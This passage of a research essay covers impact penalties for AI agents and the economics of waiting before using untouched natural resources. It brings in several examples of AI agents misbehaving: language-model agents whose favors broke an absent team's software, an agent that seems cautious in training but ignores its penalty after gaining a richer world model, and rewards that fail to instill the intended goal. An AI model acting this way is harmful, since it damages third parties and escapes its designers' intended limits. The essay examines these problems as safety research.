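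The SafeLife results also suggest that the choice of goal matters. In one version, Turner and colleagues replaced the trained network with a random formula applied to a blurred view of the game. The penalty then cut side effects by 48% on the hardest task but barely reduced them when the agent's task was to remove cells. If nearly all abilities rose and fell together, a random formula should have worked about as well as the network.

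Turner and colleagues suggested in 2019 that a few goals related to the task might work better than random ones. For example, a designer could train a factory agent to handle vases, then to clean, then to make widgets, and keep these as auxiliary rewards when giving it a more ambitious job. Any action that made those earlier jobs easier or harder would incur a penalty.

On a farm, a designer could take goals from ecosystem condition accounts, such as keeping the marsh's water table 10 centimeters below the surface or maintaining its number of native species. Most of AUP's practical use for nature probably comes from goals that someone has chosen from measurements like these.

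A goal of this kind protects only the agent's ability to restore the marsh, and the marsh itself can stay dry. Turner and colleagues proved a limit on the penalty in their 2020 paper. If the agent can get from one state to another, and back again, in at most k steps each way, its ability to pursue any goal with values between 0 and 1 differs between the two states by at most

(1 − γᵏ) / (1 − γ)

With γ at 0.99, a total ability can be as high as 100. If the agent could refill the marsh in one step, drying it out would change each ability by at most 1. The agent could then leave the marsh dry for years with almost no penalty, while the villagers' wells failed.

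### Whose abilities count

AUP uses the agent's abilities as a stand-in for people's, so it shares a limitation with relative reachability. As *An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* (2026) points out, the options it protects are the agent's own.

Suppose fertilizer from the agent's fields makes a river undrinkable for a town downstream. The agent doesn't drink, its crops grow just as well, and its auxiliary rewards concern only the farm. Its ability to earn those rewards doesn't change, so the penalty is zero at any λ. Even auxiliary rewards that cover the river may not help if the agent owns a treatment plant and the town doesn't. Turner and colleagues mentioned a related limit after the SafeLife tests: an agent may have distant effects that don't show up in its auxiliary values.

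Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues avoid this problem by counting what others will be able to achieve. When the agent finishes in state s′, it receives an extra reward of

γα · Σ P(V) · V(s′)

Each V is a possible value function, which gives the total reward somebody else could expect from s′ onward. P(V) is the probability that V is the right one, and the "caring coefficient" α sets how much the agent cares about others' reward. The agent doesn't need to know who the others are. Suppose draining a marsh earns the agent 1 extra point, and there is a 2% chance that a village depends on the marsh and would lose 100 points. With α at 1 and little discounting, the expected loss is about 2 points, so the agent leaves the marsh alone.

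A designer could use this to give some weight to a benefit that nobody has confirmed. In another version, the agent considers only the value function with the worst result, however unlikely. In the marsh example, it would refuse to drain the marsh for any gain below 100. This protects against rare disasters, but it lets one improbable user determine the agent's choice. A third version penalizes the agent for harming others but doesn't reward it for helping them, which is closer to an ordinary impact penalty.

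An agent that considers one neighbor's interests can harm another's. In one example, the shortest route to an exit crosses a garden, and the owner loses 20 points whenever somebody walks through. An agent that gave the owner's interests no weight took the shortcut. With a weight of 1 it walked around the garden, and with a weight of 10 it gave up 50 points to put up a fence. The fence kept everyone out, so a third agent had to take the longer route too.

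The coefficients are hard to choose because different agents may measure reward on very different scales. A designer would have to decide how many points of a farmer's reward equal one point of a fisherman's. The method can also give the agent a reason never to finish, because the agent loses points for its effects on others only at the end.

An agent could instead estimate others' rewards from its own. *Towards Empathic Deep Q-Learning* (2019) takes this approach and describes it as a likely complement to impact penalties. As Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues explain, the agent estimates the reward it would get in another agent's place. This works only if their goals overlap. For example, an agent rewarded only for wheat would learn nothing about a fish's needs by estimating its own reward in the river.

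*An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* describes an agent that first rules out actions that are unacceptable for the party in its care, then uses its own objective to choose among the rest. A large enough wheat harvest can outweigh a penalty, but it could not lead this agent to take an action it had ruled out. The town downstream would be protected this way only if the designer had named it as a party in the agent's care.

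### Does a penalty in the reward become a goal?

Most of these methods add a term to the agent's reward and rely on the agent acting on it. Turner came to doubt whether agents would do so. In an AXRP interview (2021), Turner noted that AUP does not address inner alignment, the problem of whether a trained system ends up with the goal its designer rewarded. Turner also questioned whether maximizing an objective was the right way to think about such systems.

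Turner later argued that reward does not specify a trained system's goals. During training, a reward strengthens whatever computation produced the rewarded behavior. Suppose a designer penalizes an agent for draining wetlands in simulated valleys where every wetland has reeds. The agent may learn only to avoid draining land with reeds. It would score perfectly in the simulator but could drain a real marsh that has no reeds.

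This objection is strong against agents like those in SafeLife, which learned from the penalty during training but didn't have to calculate it afterward. It is weaker against the nine-step planners in the gridworlds, which calculated the penalty before every move and picked the action with the best score. A designer who can apply the penalty when the agent chooses an action doesn't have to rely on training to instill it. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* adapts AUP's penalty to work with almost any scoring function and adjusts λ while the agent is in use.

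Turner has also suggested that a robot that understands language would be unlikely to break vases just because nobody mentioned them. HarvestBench gives some reason to doubt this. The models it tested knew what animals were, but many still drove over them when the score didn't count animals.

### Penalties for language-model agents

Choudhury, Sarker and Zilberstein (2026), in *The Helpful Agent Problem*, tested a penalty on language models whose work can harm outsiders. Two copies of a model work on separate tasks in shared code, and one needs a change to a file the other owns. The rules send such requests to a reviewer, who is unavailable, but the owner can still make the change as an unrewarded favor. In "trap" tasks, the obvious way to do the favor breaks software belonging to a third team, which isn't present to object. There is always a safe way to do the favor.

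The absent team is in a similar position to the town downstream. Under the penalty, both agents lost 10 points for each of the absent teams' tests that failed. The researchers ran GPT-6 Luna on 200 trap tasks in each condition. The last column below is the product of the first two.

| Condition | Tasks with a favor | Favors that did harm | Tasks with a harmful favor |
|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty or feedback | 77.5% | 43.9% | 34% |
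| Penalty for harm | 70.5% | 24.1% | 17% |
| Reports of what had failed | 82.5% | 25.5% | 21% |
| Reports that traced the exact cause | 87.0% | 20.7% | 18% |

The penalty halved the number of tasks with a harmful favor, partly because the agents helped each other less. Sometimes they found a safer way to help. In one task, the owner raised a shared limit from 100 to 1,000 for every team when there was no penalty. With the penalty, it left the shared limit at 100 and added a separate one for the team that needed it. In another task, the penalized owner made no change, although the favor it did without the penalty had been harmless.

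Feedback alone worked about as well as the penalty and did not reduce favors. The penalty also came with repeated reports of the points lost, so the experiment can't separate the effect of losing points from the effect of the information. The choice of model mattered more than either. In the main experiment, which had no penalty, Claude Sonnet 5.5 did harm in at most 1.4% of its trap favors, while the other three models did harm in 25% to 75% of theirs.

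Choudhury and colleagues told the agents exactly which harm would lose them points, so their experiment does not test a general impact measure like AUP. Like HarvestBench, the experiment deals with unweighted value. The absent teams had already written tests that failed when their software broke, but few marshes have a comparable way to detect damage.

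## Can a penalty protect something the agent's model leaves out?

Relative reachability and AUP both start from the agent's own description of the world. Suppose the agent's model represents an actual world w by the state m(w), and a deviation measure d compares that state with a baseline b. Then for any two worlds w₁ and w₂:

If m(w₁) = m(w₂), then d(m(w₁), b) = d(m(w₂), b).

So λ · d(m(w₁), b) = λ · d(m(w₂), b) for every λ.

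If two outcomes look identical in the model, they receive the same penalty. The proof assumes nothing about d, so this holds for any choice of d.

If the four-state valley's description leaves out the wetland, only two states remain, field and no field. The agent can still build on either site, and because its model includes the richer soil, it gets a reward of 10 for draining the wetland and 9 for using the other site. Both actions lead to the same state, so they have the same deviation x and score 10 − λx and 9 − λx. Draining therefore scores one point higher at every λ. If λx is more than 10, the agent does nothing, and otherwise it drains the wetland. Under relative reachability, x is zero because the agent can clear the field again, so it drains the wetland however large λ is.

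In *Avoiding Negative Side Effects due to Incomplete Knowledge of AI Systems*, Saisubramanian, Zilberstein and Kamar (2020) point out that AUP and the bonus for future tasks both assume a state description good enough to calculate the deviations. They regard gaps in the description as inevitable. One of their examples is a self-driving car that drives fast through puddles and soaks pedestrians because its model doesn't include the splash as undesirable.

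A penalty can also be based on actual damage, measured by someone outside the model, but an agent that can't tell safe actions from harmful ones may then avoid both. *An intelligent satellite must do nothing well* (2026) describes a satellite that moves between viewpoints. Allowing it to drift halved its fuel use, measured as speed change, from 6.8 to 3.4 meters per second. But when the planner recorded positions only as points on a grid, drifting left the satellite between points, and the planner treated it as still at the last one. The satellite then entered a forbidden zone in 32.5% of episodes. Another agent was trained with penalties for entering the zone, but its states didn't distinguish safe drifts from unsafe ones, so it almost stopped drifting and used 12.6 meters per second. Similarly, if an inspector fined a farm agent for draining wetlands, but the agent's maps didn't show which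 plots were wet, it might stop building fields anywhere.

### What each kind of hidden value gets

Unweighted value, which the agent's model includes but its reward ignores, is the easiest to protect. Saisubramanian and colleagues distinguish observing a side effect from recognizing that it is one. A robot may detect that it scratched a wall without having any information that people mind. An impact penalty applies to the scratch whether or not the robot has that information. If the model includes a marsh, the village wells and the flow of water between them, the penalty for draining the marsh also covers the wells drying up, even though the reward depends only on wheat.

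A penalty partly protects undiscovered value. Suppose the model includes the marsh and the wells but not the wells' dependence on the marsh. Draining the marsh still has a penalty because the marsh disappears, and that may be enough to save the wells. But the penalty is too small, since it leaves out the loss of the wells. The agent may also harm the marsh indirectly, by pumping water out of a gravel pit a kilometer away. If the pit and the marsh share groundwater that the model omits, the marsh dries out in reality but stays wet in the model, so there is no penalty for its loss.

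India lost most of its vultures in this indirect way. A model that included every vulture in the country but left out diclofenac's effect on their kidneys would have predicted no change in their numbers when farmers began buying the drug.

A penalty protects unmodelled value only by luck, when harming the resource also disturbs something the model includes. Suppose the model has no wetland but tracks the river's depth in summer, because barges carry the harvest. The wetland feeds the river in dry months, and records from other valleys show that rivers get shallower after farmers build on low ground. Draining the wetland then incurs a penalty, so the wetland may survive because of the barges. The ozone layer would have had no such protection, because a 1930 model of refrigerators would have included nothing that CFCs visibly disturbed for the next forty years.

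People can also protect something the agent's model leaves out by changing the agent's surroundings. *Mitigating Negative Side Effects via Environment Shaping* (Saisubramanian and Zilberstein, 2021) describes a robot that dirties a rug by pushing a box over it. The robot has no information about the rug, so a person rearranges the room and the robot plans its task in the new layout. A fence around a marsh would work the same way, but only if somebody knew the marsh was worth protecting.

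### Won't a capable agent model aquifers anyway?

Any current language model can explain how a marsh recharges an aquifer. One might therefore expect an agent powerful enough to threaten aquifers to include them in its model, in which case leaving out the wetland would be a problem only for weak systems.

The best support for this reply is a theorem. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, consider an agent that can pursue many different goals, each a sequence of up to n subgoals, and that succeeds at least 1 − δ times as often as the best possible agent. They prove that anyone who can observe its choices can extract from them a model of how the world works. The method is to offer the agent pairs of incompatible goals. Its choice shows which one is more achievable, and enough choices pin down the probability P that an action leads from one state to another,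 with an error of at most

√(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)))

So an agent that is good at a wide range of long tasks must have learned a great deal about its environment. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the result to agents that see only part of their environment and to agents that act partly at random.

The formula gives a weaker guarantee for rare events. With n at 51 and δ at 0.1, the agent's estimate of a probability of one half must be within 0.11. For a probability of one in a thousand, the error can be almost 0.007, nearly seven times the probability itself. An agent this competent could treat a one-in-a-thousand chance of ruining an aquifer as zero, and Richens and colleagues note that such agents need not learn rare transitions.

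The theorem also assumes that every state can be reached from every other. This assumption fails in a valley where nobody can restore the wetland once it is lost, so the proof doesn't cover irreversible losses, which impact penalties are mainly meant to prevent.

An agent with a narrow task has even less reason to learn about idle-looking resources. *A Relative Ignorability Framework for Decision-Relevant Observability* (2025) tested a reinforcement learner in a four-square world with part of the state hidden from it. When the hidden part had no effect on the agent's moves, the agent earned 9.79 on average, close to the best possible. When the hidden part sometimes reversed the moves, the agent earned 7.06. Training for reward therefore favors learning about whatever affects the choice of action, and a wetland that adds nothing to the farm's reward doesn't affect that choice. Designers work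 on the same principle. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) describes a model as capturing selected properties of the environment that are relevant to its purpose.

The reply is probably right about general-purpose agents and well-studied systems. But an agent can know how aquifers work without having measurements of the one under a particular valley. And in 1930, even the most competent refrigeration engineer would not have included the ozone layer in their model.

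### When the model includes too much

A very detailed model has the opposite problem. Because weather is chaotic, tiny disturbances grow into large ones, so in a model that is detailed enough, every action eventually changes almost everything.

Suppose the valley's model has 1,000 variables. One is the wetland, and the other 999 describe things such as the wind at a particular spot next month, all of which any action will change. If the deviation is the share of variables changed, building on dry ground scores 0.999 and draining scores 1. The agent prefers dry ground to draining only if λ is above 1,000, and it prefers dry ground to doing nothing only if λ is below about 9. No λ satisfies both conditions, so the penalty protects the wetland no better than it did when the model left the wetland out.

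The change from one problem to the other could come suddenly. *low impact*, an online reference page about agents designed to avoid large side effects, describes an agent that appears careful during training, when its small model has few links between its actions and the rest of the world. Later it adopts a better model in which each action affects everything. The penalty then reaches its maximum whatever the agent does, so the agent behaves as if it had no penalty. It may steer a storm toward a target, since this adds nothing to the penalty if its actions are already rearranging the whole atmosphere. Or it may build a weather-control system so that its later actions disturb the weather less.

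Lindner and colleagues reject making the agent worse at prediction, even though it would help with chaos, because an agent needs to predict side effects to avoid them. They add that an advanced system might change its own description of the world to improve its predictions, and designers would then no longer control how detailed that description is.

### Coarse variables and probabilities

Armstrong and Levinstein proposed two remedies together. One is to sort possible worlds into cells according to the values of their chosen variables, such as the air pressure in Dhaka. Worlds that agree on all these variables count as the same world, even if every atom is in a different place. The other is to compare probabilities instead of single histories:

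R = max |P(V | on) − P(V | off)|

V is one possible combination of values. The formula calculates how much switching the system on changes the probability of each combination, and takes the largest change.

Their example is a system that makes breakfast for an unpredictable voter on the day of a very close election. The voter has apricots instead of biscuits and, partly for that reason, votes for Alice, who wins. Compared with what would have happened if the voter had eaten biscuits, the impact is enormous. But nobody could have predicted the effect, and the probability that Alice would win was about the same with either breakfast. Naiff and Goel likewise conclude that only predictable effects should count.

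Suppose the tracked variable in the valley is whether the village floods next year. Building on dry ground changes the weather in ways nobody can predict, so the chance of a flood stays at 10%. Draining the wetland raises it to 25%. The deviations are 0 and 0.15, and any λ above about 6.7 protects the wetland.

The formula as written becomes very weak, though, when the list of variables is long. Suppose the designer tracks the wetland together with 20 unrelated variables, each equally likely to be high or low. The wetland is then intact in about a million equally likely combinations. Draining it reduces the probability of each one from roughly one in a million to zero, so R is only about one in a million even though the wetland is certain to disappear. Comparing the variables one at a time would give a deviation of 1. A long list needs one of the "softer" versions of the formula that Armstrong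 and Levinstein allow for.

*low impact* raises another difficulty with counting only predictable effects, which is that the penalty might treat releasing a poison as acceptable as long as nobody knows whom it will hurt. Suppose the poison will kill 10 people at random in a city of a million. Each person's chance of survival falls by only one in 100,000, but the change in the number of deaths in the city is obvious. Whether the penalty registers the poison depends on which of these variables the designer tracks.

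An agent's ignorance also lowers its penalty. Armstrong and Levinstein note that if an agent can't predict something well, its estimates with and without its own activity will be closer together. They count this as an advantage, because it separates accidental effects from deliberate ones. It's also a weakness when the penalty is meant to protect natural systems, because an agent that doesn't know how drainage affects wells will think dry wells about equally likely whether or not it drains the marsh.

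### Who picks the variables?

Armstrong and Levinstein advise against using the system's own electricity use as a variable, because it changes as soon as anyone switches the system on, but the whole county's electricity use might work. The definitions needn't be exact, since each variable matters only as one of a huge number.

The list of billions of variables was meant to help stop a very powerful system from taking over the world, since such a system could hardly do so without disturbing some of them. But a farm agent that drains one marsh doesn't affect Dhaka's air pressure or the Shanghai stock exchange. For a local loss to register, somebody has to add local variables to the list, and a land surveyor who regards marshes as wasteland might not add any.

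A designer could leave the choice to a learning algorithm, as Turner and colleagues did in SafeLife when they trained a network to compress each view of the game into one number. They suspected that one number couldn't properly describe a large variety of levels, which could make the penalty less meaningful. A network trained to reproduce typical scenes may also drop rare features, such as a particular spring or orchid.

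A penalty can fail even when the agent's model includes the right object, because the penalty may measure the wrong property of it. Lindner and colleagues imagine an AI system that runs a chemical plant and is rewarded for production and penalized for the mass of waste it releases. Several reactions make the product, and each leaves different waste. Suppose one reaction releases 100 kilograms of harmless oxygen, another releases 10 kilograms of something toxic, and both earn a reward of 10. If the penalty is λ per kilogram, their scores are 10 − 100λ and 10 − 10λ. At any positive λ below 1, the system chooses the toxic reaction over the harmless one, and at any λ above 1, it shuts the plant.

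Measuring toxicity instead of mass would solve this case, but it would not have helped Midgley's team, because a penalty on poisonous or flammable coolants would have favored CFCs. Lindner and colleagues also point out that a penalty on all change discourages unplanned benefits, such as a cheap way for the plant to remove carbon dioxide from the air.

### What an intact vase reveals

An agent might be able to infer what people care about from its surroundings, so that the designer doesn't have to choose every weight. *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World* (Shah, Krasheninnikov and colleagues, 2019) starts from the observation that people have usually been acting in a place before a robot arrives. If a vase in the middle of a busy room is unbroken, people have probably been walking around it.

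Their method assumes that a person, Alice, gets reward from a weighted sum of features, such as the number of broken vases. For each set of weights θ, it calculates how likely Alice would have been to leave the room in the state s₀ that the robot finds, adding up all the possible pasts:

P(s₀ | θ) = Σ P(past, s₀ | θ)

The method then looks for the weights that make s₀ most likely, while favoring small ones. In the vase experiment, Alice tells the robot to go to a purple door and forgets to mention the vase in its path. If Alice hadn't cared about vases, this one would probably be broken by now. The method therefore gives broken vases a negative weight, and the robot walks around the vase.

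The team compared this with two penalties in a set of small worlds:

| Test | Penalty on changed features | Relative reachability | Inference from the starting state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vase in the robot's way | Avoids it | Avoids it | Avoids it |
| Moving toy train | Breaks it to stop it moving | Avoids it | Avoids it |
| Basket with some apples in it | Picks none | Picks none | Picks more |
| Train that needs a new battery | Lets it stop | Lets it stop | Delivers a battery |
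| Vase far from Alice's route | Avoids it | Avoids it | Breaks it |

In the battery test, the robot's task gave no reward for keeping the train running. The method succeeded there and with the apples because it infers which changes people want, while a penalty discourages all changes. It failed with the distant vase because Alice would never have passed it, so finding it intact was no evidence that she cared about it. When the robot was unsure where Alice had started, it considered routes on which she would have broken the vase, so it avoided the vase.

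These worlds were tiny, and the researchers wrote the features by hand and gave the robot an exact model of how each world worked. If no feature represents the wetland, the method can't give it a weight and so can't account for its value.

Most untouched natural resources resemble the distant vase. *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (2020) treats the starting state as a choice people made among all the states they could have left behind. An intact marsh is therefore evidence that people value it only if they could have drained it and had some reason to. Suppose an agent starts with a 50% probability that the villagers care about their marsh, and assumes that villagers who care would never drain it. If indifferent villagers had only a 1% chance of having drained it, because nobody owned a pump, finding it intact raises the probability that they care to 50.3%. If indifferent villagers had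 a 90% chance of having drained it, finding it intact raises that probability to 91%.

Before the 1920s, California's farmers left most of the Central Valley's groundwater in the ground because they couldn't pump it on a large scale, not because they wanted to keep the land from sinking. Shah and colleagues acknowledge that their method would not even infer that people want oxygen in the atmosphere, since people didn't put it there.

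In the experiments, the longer the robot assumed Alice had been active, the stronger the evidence from an unbroken vase became. For a marsh, the relevant period begins when people could first drain it, which may be centuries after they settled beside it. An agent that starts counting from when they settled there will overestimate how much they care about the marsh, though this error favors protecting it.

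Resources that people have already used raise a worse problem. In the battery test, one of two batteries was missing. The method inferred both that Alice wanted the train to run and that she didn't want batteries, because either preference could explain the missing battery. It also gave apples a negative weight while they were still on the tree. An agent that arrived in a valley where farmers had drained half the marshes could similarly conclude that people dislike marshes, and drain the rest.

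Deliberate protection does leave better evidence. People build fences, route a road around a marsh, or repair a sluice every spring to keep the water in, and they rarely do so for something they don't care about. If 30% of villages that care about their marsh fence it, and only 1% of the others do, seeing a fence raises a 50% chance that a village cares to about 97%. But most fences protect something whose value somebody had already recognized, so they help with unweighted value much more than with undiscovered value. Old customs may be an exception. A ban on cutting reeds could have kept a village's wells full for generations without anyone knowing why, and an agent that gave the ban some weight would protect the wells too.

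## When is it worth waiting before using an untouched resource?

An agent may not be able to tell what an intact marsh is worth, but it could leave the marsh alone until somebody has studied it. The downside of waiting is that the village goes without the wheat in the meantime, and the study may find nothing. Economists have worked on this choice since the 1960s, when they began to ask how to weigh preserving a park or a canyon against building a dam.

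### The value of keeping a choice open

In *Collective-Consumption Services of Individual-Consumption Goods* (1964), Burton Weisbrod imagined that Sequoia National Park had a private owner who could not cover its costs from entrance fees. The owner would close the park and might fell the trees. Yet many people who had never visited would pay something to keep the chance of going one day, and the owner would have no way to collect that money. Weisbrod called this amount option value.

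Later economists gave "option value" a narrower meaning. Suppose a villager has a one in ten chance of needing reeds from the marsh next year and would then value them at 40, so the expected benefit is 4. If the villager dislikes risk and would pay 5 today for guaranteed access, the extra 1 is the option value. It resembles the margin people pay on insurance, and a villager indifferent to risk would not pay it.

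In *Conservation Reconsidered* (1967), John Krutilla pointed out that technology keeps making manufactured goods cheaper but can't reproduce natural places. Those places should therefore become more valuable over time compared with whatever people would build there. Krutilla and two colleagues later applied this to a proposed dam in Hells Canyon, on the border of Idaho and Oregon. They calculated how large the benefit of preserving the canyon would have to be, which is often easier than measuring the benefit. They found that the canyon was worth more without the dam if its first year of recreation was worth at least about $80,000, and they estimated that year at about $900,000.

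Ten years after Weisbrod's work, *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (Arrow and Fisher, 1974) took up a complaint that studies of pollution damage treated chance events as certainties. The paper showed that an irreversible choice calls for extra caution even from a planner who doesn't mind risk, provided the planner will know more later. Claude Henry independently reached a similar result the same year. Once a planner drains the marsh, they can no longer act on later news about its worth, whether good or bad. Quasi-option value is the value that preservation gains by keeping the planner free to respond to such news.

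### A choice in two periods

Suppose a company can develop a marsh and earn 3 in each of two periods, but nobody can restore the marsh afterward. If the company leaves it alone, the marsh yields nothing in period one. At the start of period two, researchers learn whether the marsh supplies something worth 20, which has a probability of 0.2, or nothing.

| Plan | Period one | Period two | Expected total |
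|---|---|---|---|
| Develop now | 3 | 3 | 6 |
| Never develop | 0 | 20 with probability 0.2, otherwise 0 | 4 |
| Wait, then decide | 0 | 20 if the marsh is valuable, otherwise 3 from developing it | 6.4 |

A planner who compared only the first two plans would develop the marsh, since 6 is more than 4, but waiting is worth more than either, at 6.4. The quasi-option value is 6.4 − 4, or 2.4, and it comes from the 80% of cases in which the marsh proves worthless and the company can still earn 3 from it.

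The advantage of waiting over developing now is much smaller, at 0.4. Investment theory also has an option value, which Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck popularized in the 1990s. Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, examined how it relates to the environmental one, and Traeger (2014), in *On option values in environmental and resource economics*, gives the exact relation. Quasi-option value, here 2.4, is the value of learning for someone who has already decided to preserve, while Dixit and Pindyck's option value, here 0.4, is the net value of preserving. A campaigner who cited 2.4 as the gain from sparing the marsh would therefore overstate it sixfold.

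The smaller figure also limits what research is worth. If somebody must pay for a survey to get the answer in period two, that survey is worth at most 0.4. A survey finished before period one would be worth up to 2.8, because the company could then develop a worthless marsh immediately and earn the full 6. Studying idle land is therefore more valuable before anyone has a plan for it.

### When waiting is a mistake

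According to the OECD, quasi-option value requires uncertainty, irreversibility and an opportunity to learn. The two-period case shows how easily the decision whether to wait changes without these conditions.

| Change to the example | Develop now | Wait |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6 | 6.4 |
| Nobody will learn anything | 6 | 4 |
| Delay costs the company an extra 1 | 6 | 5.4 |
| The chance that the marsh is valuable is 15% | 6 | 5.55 |
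| The company can restore the marsh at no cost | 9.4 | 6.4 |

Learning is the hardest condition to meet for undiscovered value. Suppose researchers settle the question by period two with probability q. Waiting is then worth 4 + 2.4q, which is more than 6 only if q is above five sixths. Such research can take decades, as it did with CFCs. If nobody is studying a marsh, leaving it alone for a decade may teach people nothing, so the case for preserving it has to rest on what they already have reason to expect.

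A company also has its own reason to wait when its spending would be irreversible. The OECD mentions fishing fleets, which owners can't easily convert to another use. Similarly, a company that buys dredgers before anyone has studied the marsh may be left with dredgers it can't use.

The choice also changes when the company can develop only part of the marsh. Hanemann (1989), in *Information and the concept of option value*, found that some conclusions about option value then need modifying. Suppose the possible benefit is a drug from a shrub, and a tenth of the marsh holds enough shrubs to supply it. Developing the other nine tenths now earns 5.4. The remaining tenth adds an expected 4 from the drug and 0.24 from later development, for a total of 9.64, far more than waiting with the whole marsh. But if the marsh protects wells by keeping the water table high, a tenth of it may be worth almost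 nothing. A small reserve is therefore a weaker safeguard than it looks, because a planner who doesn't know what a marsh does can't know which case applies.

### How an impact penalty handles the same choice

Impact penalties also discourage an agent from closing off possibilities. Lindner and colleagues don't mention option value in their survey of these penalties, so the comparison here is an inference from the formulas.

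Suppose an agent faces the two-period case and earns reward only from development. Developing now scores 6 − λd, where d is the deviation for losing the marsh. Developing in period two scores 3 − λd, and never developing scores 0. Developing in period two always scores 3 less than developing now, so the agent never waits for information. It develops the marsh immediately if λd is below 6 and never develops it if λd is above 6.

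An agent that never develops the marsh leaves people with an expected 4, which is 2.4 less than they would get by waiting. This loss equals the quasi-option value. The penalty keeps the option open but gives the agent no reason to use it. A designer can recover the loss by starting with a high λ and lowering it if researchers find that the marsh does nothing, so that the agent then develops it in period two. This policy gives people the full expected 6.4. Lindner and colleagues suggest a related arrangement, in which a large penalty signals that the designer should give feedback.

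An economist needs the 20 and the 0.2 for this calculation. Relative reachability uses a count of lost states instead, and AUP uses random goals. Both then multiply the result by λ. This lets a designer protect a marsh when nobody can supply either number. But the count stays the same even after researchers have shown that the marsh is worthless, because developing it still rules out just as many states.

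Setting λ too low can lose much more than setting it too high. Let V be what the marsh is worth if it proves valuable, still with a probability of 0.2. Compared with waiting, people lose 2.4 if λ is too high, whatever V is. If λ is too low, they lose 0.2V − 3.6, provided V is large enough for waiting to be the best plan. At a V of 20, the loss from too high a λ is six times the loss from too low a λ. The two losses are equal at a V of 30, and at 200 too low a λ loses 36.4. When nobody knows V, this favors a high λ, since too much caution can lose only what development would have earned. However, this argument assumes that the gains from development are modest and known, which would not be true of land that might feed a starving region.

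### Minimum standards and precaution

Some economists have tried to do without probabilities. In *Resource Conservation* (1952), Siegfried von Ciriacy-Wantrup proposed a safe minimum standard, which means keeping a species or other renewable resource above the level from which it could no longer recover. Richard Bishop (1978) added an exception for cases where the cost to society would be unacceptably large.

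One way to justify such a rule is to choose the plan with the smallest regret, which is the gap between what a plan yields and what the best plan would have yielded.

| Plan | Regret if the marsh is worth 20 | Regret if it is worthless |
|---|---|---|
| Develop now | 14 | 0 |
| Never develop | 0 | 6 |
| Wait | 0 | 3 |

Waiting has a maximum regret of 3, the lowest of the three, and this result doesn't depend on the 0.2. But another cautious rule, which picks the plan with the best worst case, favors developing now, because that guarantees 6 while waiting might earn only 3. Ready and Bishop (1991) found that the case for a safe minimum standard could reverse in a similar way when they set up the same problem slightly differently. Both rules need a complete list of possibilities, so neither accounts for a benefit that nobody has imagined.

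The practical difficulty is deciding which losses are unacceptable. In 1978 the US Supreme Court stopped the nearly finished Tellico Dam in Tennessee because it would have destroyed the only known habitat of the snail darter, a small fish. Congress then created a committee with the power to exempt projects from the Endangered Species Act. The committee refused to exempt Tellico after its economists found that the dam's benefits would not cover even the cost of finishing it. Congress exempted the dam anyway in 1979. Biologists later found snail darters in other streams, and the government removed the fish from the endangered list in 2022. The court had acted on what people knew in 1978, and a few more years of searching would have changed the estimate of what the dam put at risk.

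The precautionary principle applies similar thinking to policy. Under the version in the 1992 Rio Declaration, governments facing a threat of serious or irreversible damage should not use scientific uncertainty as a reason to postpone cost-effective measures to prevent it. Stricter versions forbid an activity until its supporters have shown that it is safe.

In *Laws of Fear* (2005), the legal scholar Cass Sunstein objected that the strict version of the precautionary principle forbids every option, including doing nothing, because delays and bans create risks of their own. After the Fukushima accident in 2011, for example, Japan shut down its nuclear plants and burned more fossil fuel, and electricity prices rose. In *Be Cautious with the Precautionary Principle* (2019), Neidell, Uchida and Veronesi estimated that the higher prices led people to use less energy in cold weather, and that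 this killed more people than the accident did. Such deaths are easy to overlook because nobody can identify the people who would have lived. Impact penalties have the same bias, since they discourage unplanned benefits along with unplanned harm.

The designer who sets λ therefore decides how much harm from inaction to accept. Lindner and colleagues quote a suggestion by Turner and colleagues that λ represents how badly the designer thinks the reward might be misspecified. This reading is reasonable, but it means that designers get the least protection when they are most confident, and the Aral planners were very confident.

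Lindner and colleagues also suggest reading λ as a stand-in for a limit. Suppose draining the first hectare of a marsh earns the agent 20, the next 18, the next 16 and so on. A designer who would accept losing 5 hectares can set the penalty at 11 per hectare, because the fifth hectare earns 12 and the sixth earns 10. If the price of wheat then doubles, doubling these earnings, the same penalty lets the agent drain 8 hectares. A designer who wants a safe minimum standard should therefore write the limit itself into the agent's instructions, or raise the penalty whenever prices rise.

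Designers usually find λ by trying values and watching what the agent does. Lindner and colleagues compare this to testing a trading program, first on historical data and then on deliberately extreme cases. Designers could likewise test a farm agent on a simulated Aral Sea. But historical cases include only the harms that people eventually noticed, so an agent could pass them all and still destroy something they don't cover.

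### Metal on the Pacific seabed

Mining companies and governments are now deciding whether to mine or wait in the Clarion-Clipperton Zone, a plain 4,000 to 6,000 meters deep between Mexico and Hawaii. It is scattered with polymetallic nodules, potato-sized lumps rich in manganese, nickel, cobalt and copper. Nodules grow a few millimeters in a million years, so nobody can replace them once they are mined. Sponges and other animals live attached to the nodules. Rabone and colleagues (2023) estimated that about nine in ten animal species in the zone had not been scientifically described.

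Supporters of seabed mining want metals for batteries and electronics, and a secure supply of them. Tomesco (2026), in *US opens vast Pacific seabed to mining*, reports that the US government is pushing for domestic sources of critical minerals. One company's two applications to explore in international waters cover more than 1.4 billion tonnes of inferred resources, according to *American Ocean Minerals finishes first offshore exploration mission in Cook Islands*. Leaving the nodules alone may also harm nature elsewhere, since companies in Indonesia, the largest producer of nickel, clear rainforest to mine it. This argument holds only if seabed metal replaces metal from land instead of adding to it. The need is also less urgent than it seemed a decade ago, because many electric cars now use iron phosphate batteries, which contain no nickel or cobalt.

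*Evidence of dark oxygen production at the abyssal seafloor* (Sweetman, Smith and colleagues, 2024) suggested that the nodules might also produce oxygen, which nobody had suspected. The researchers lowered chambers that each sealed off a patch of seabed and the water just above it. Oxygen in such a chamber normally falls as the organisms inside use it up, but over two days it rose to more than three times the background level. The researchers proposed that differences in electric potential within the nodules were splitting seawater into hydrogen and oxygen. If they were right, the nodules had the kind of undiscovered value that the price of nickel doesn't include.

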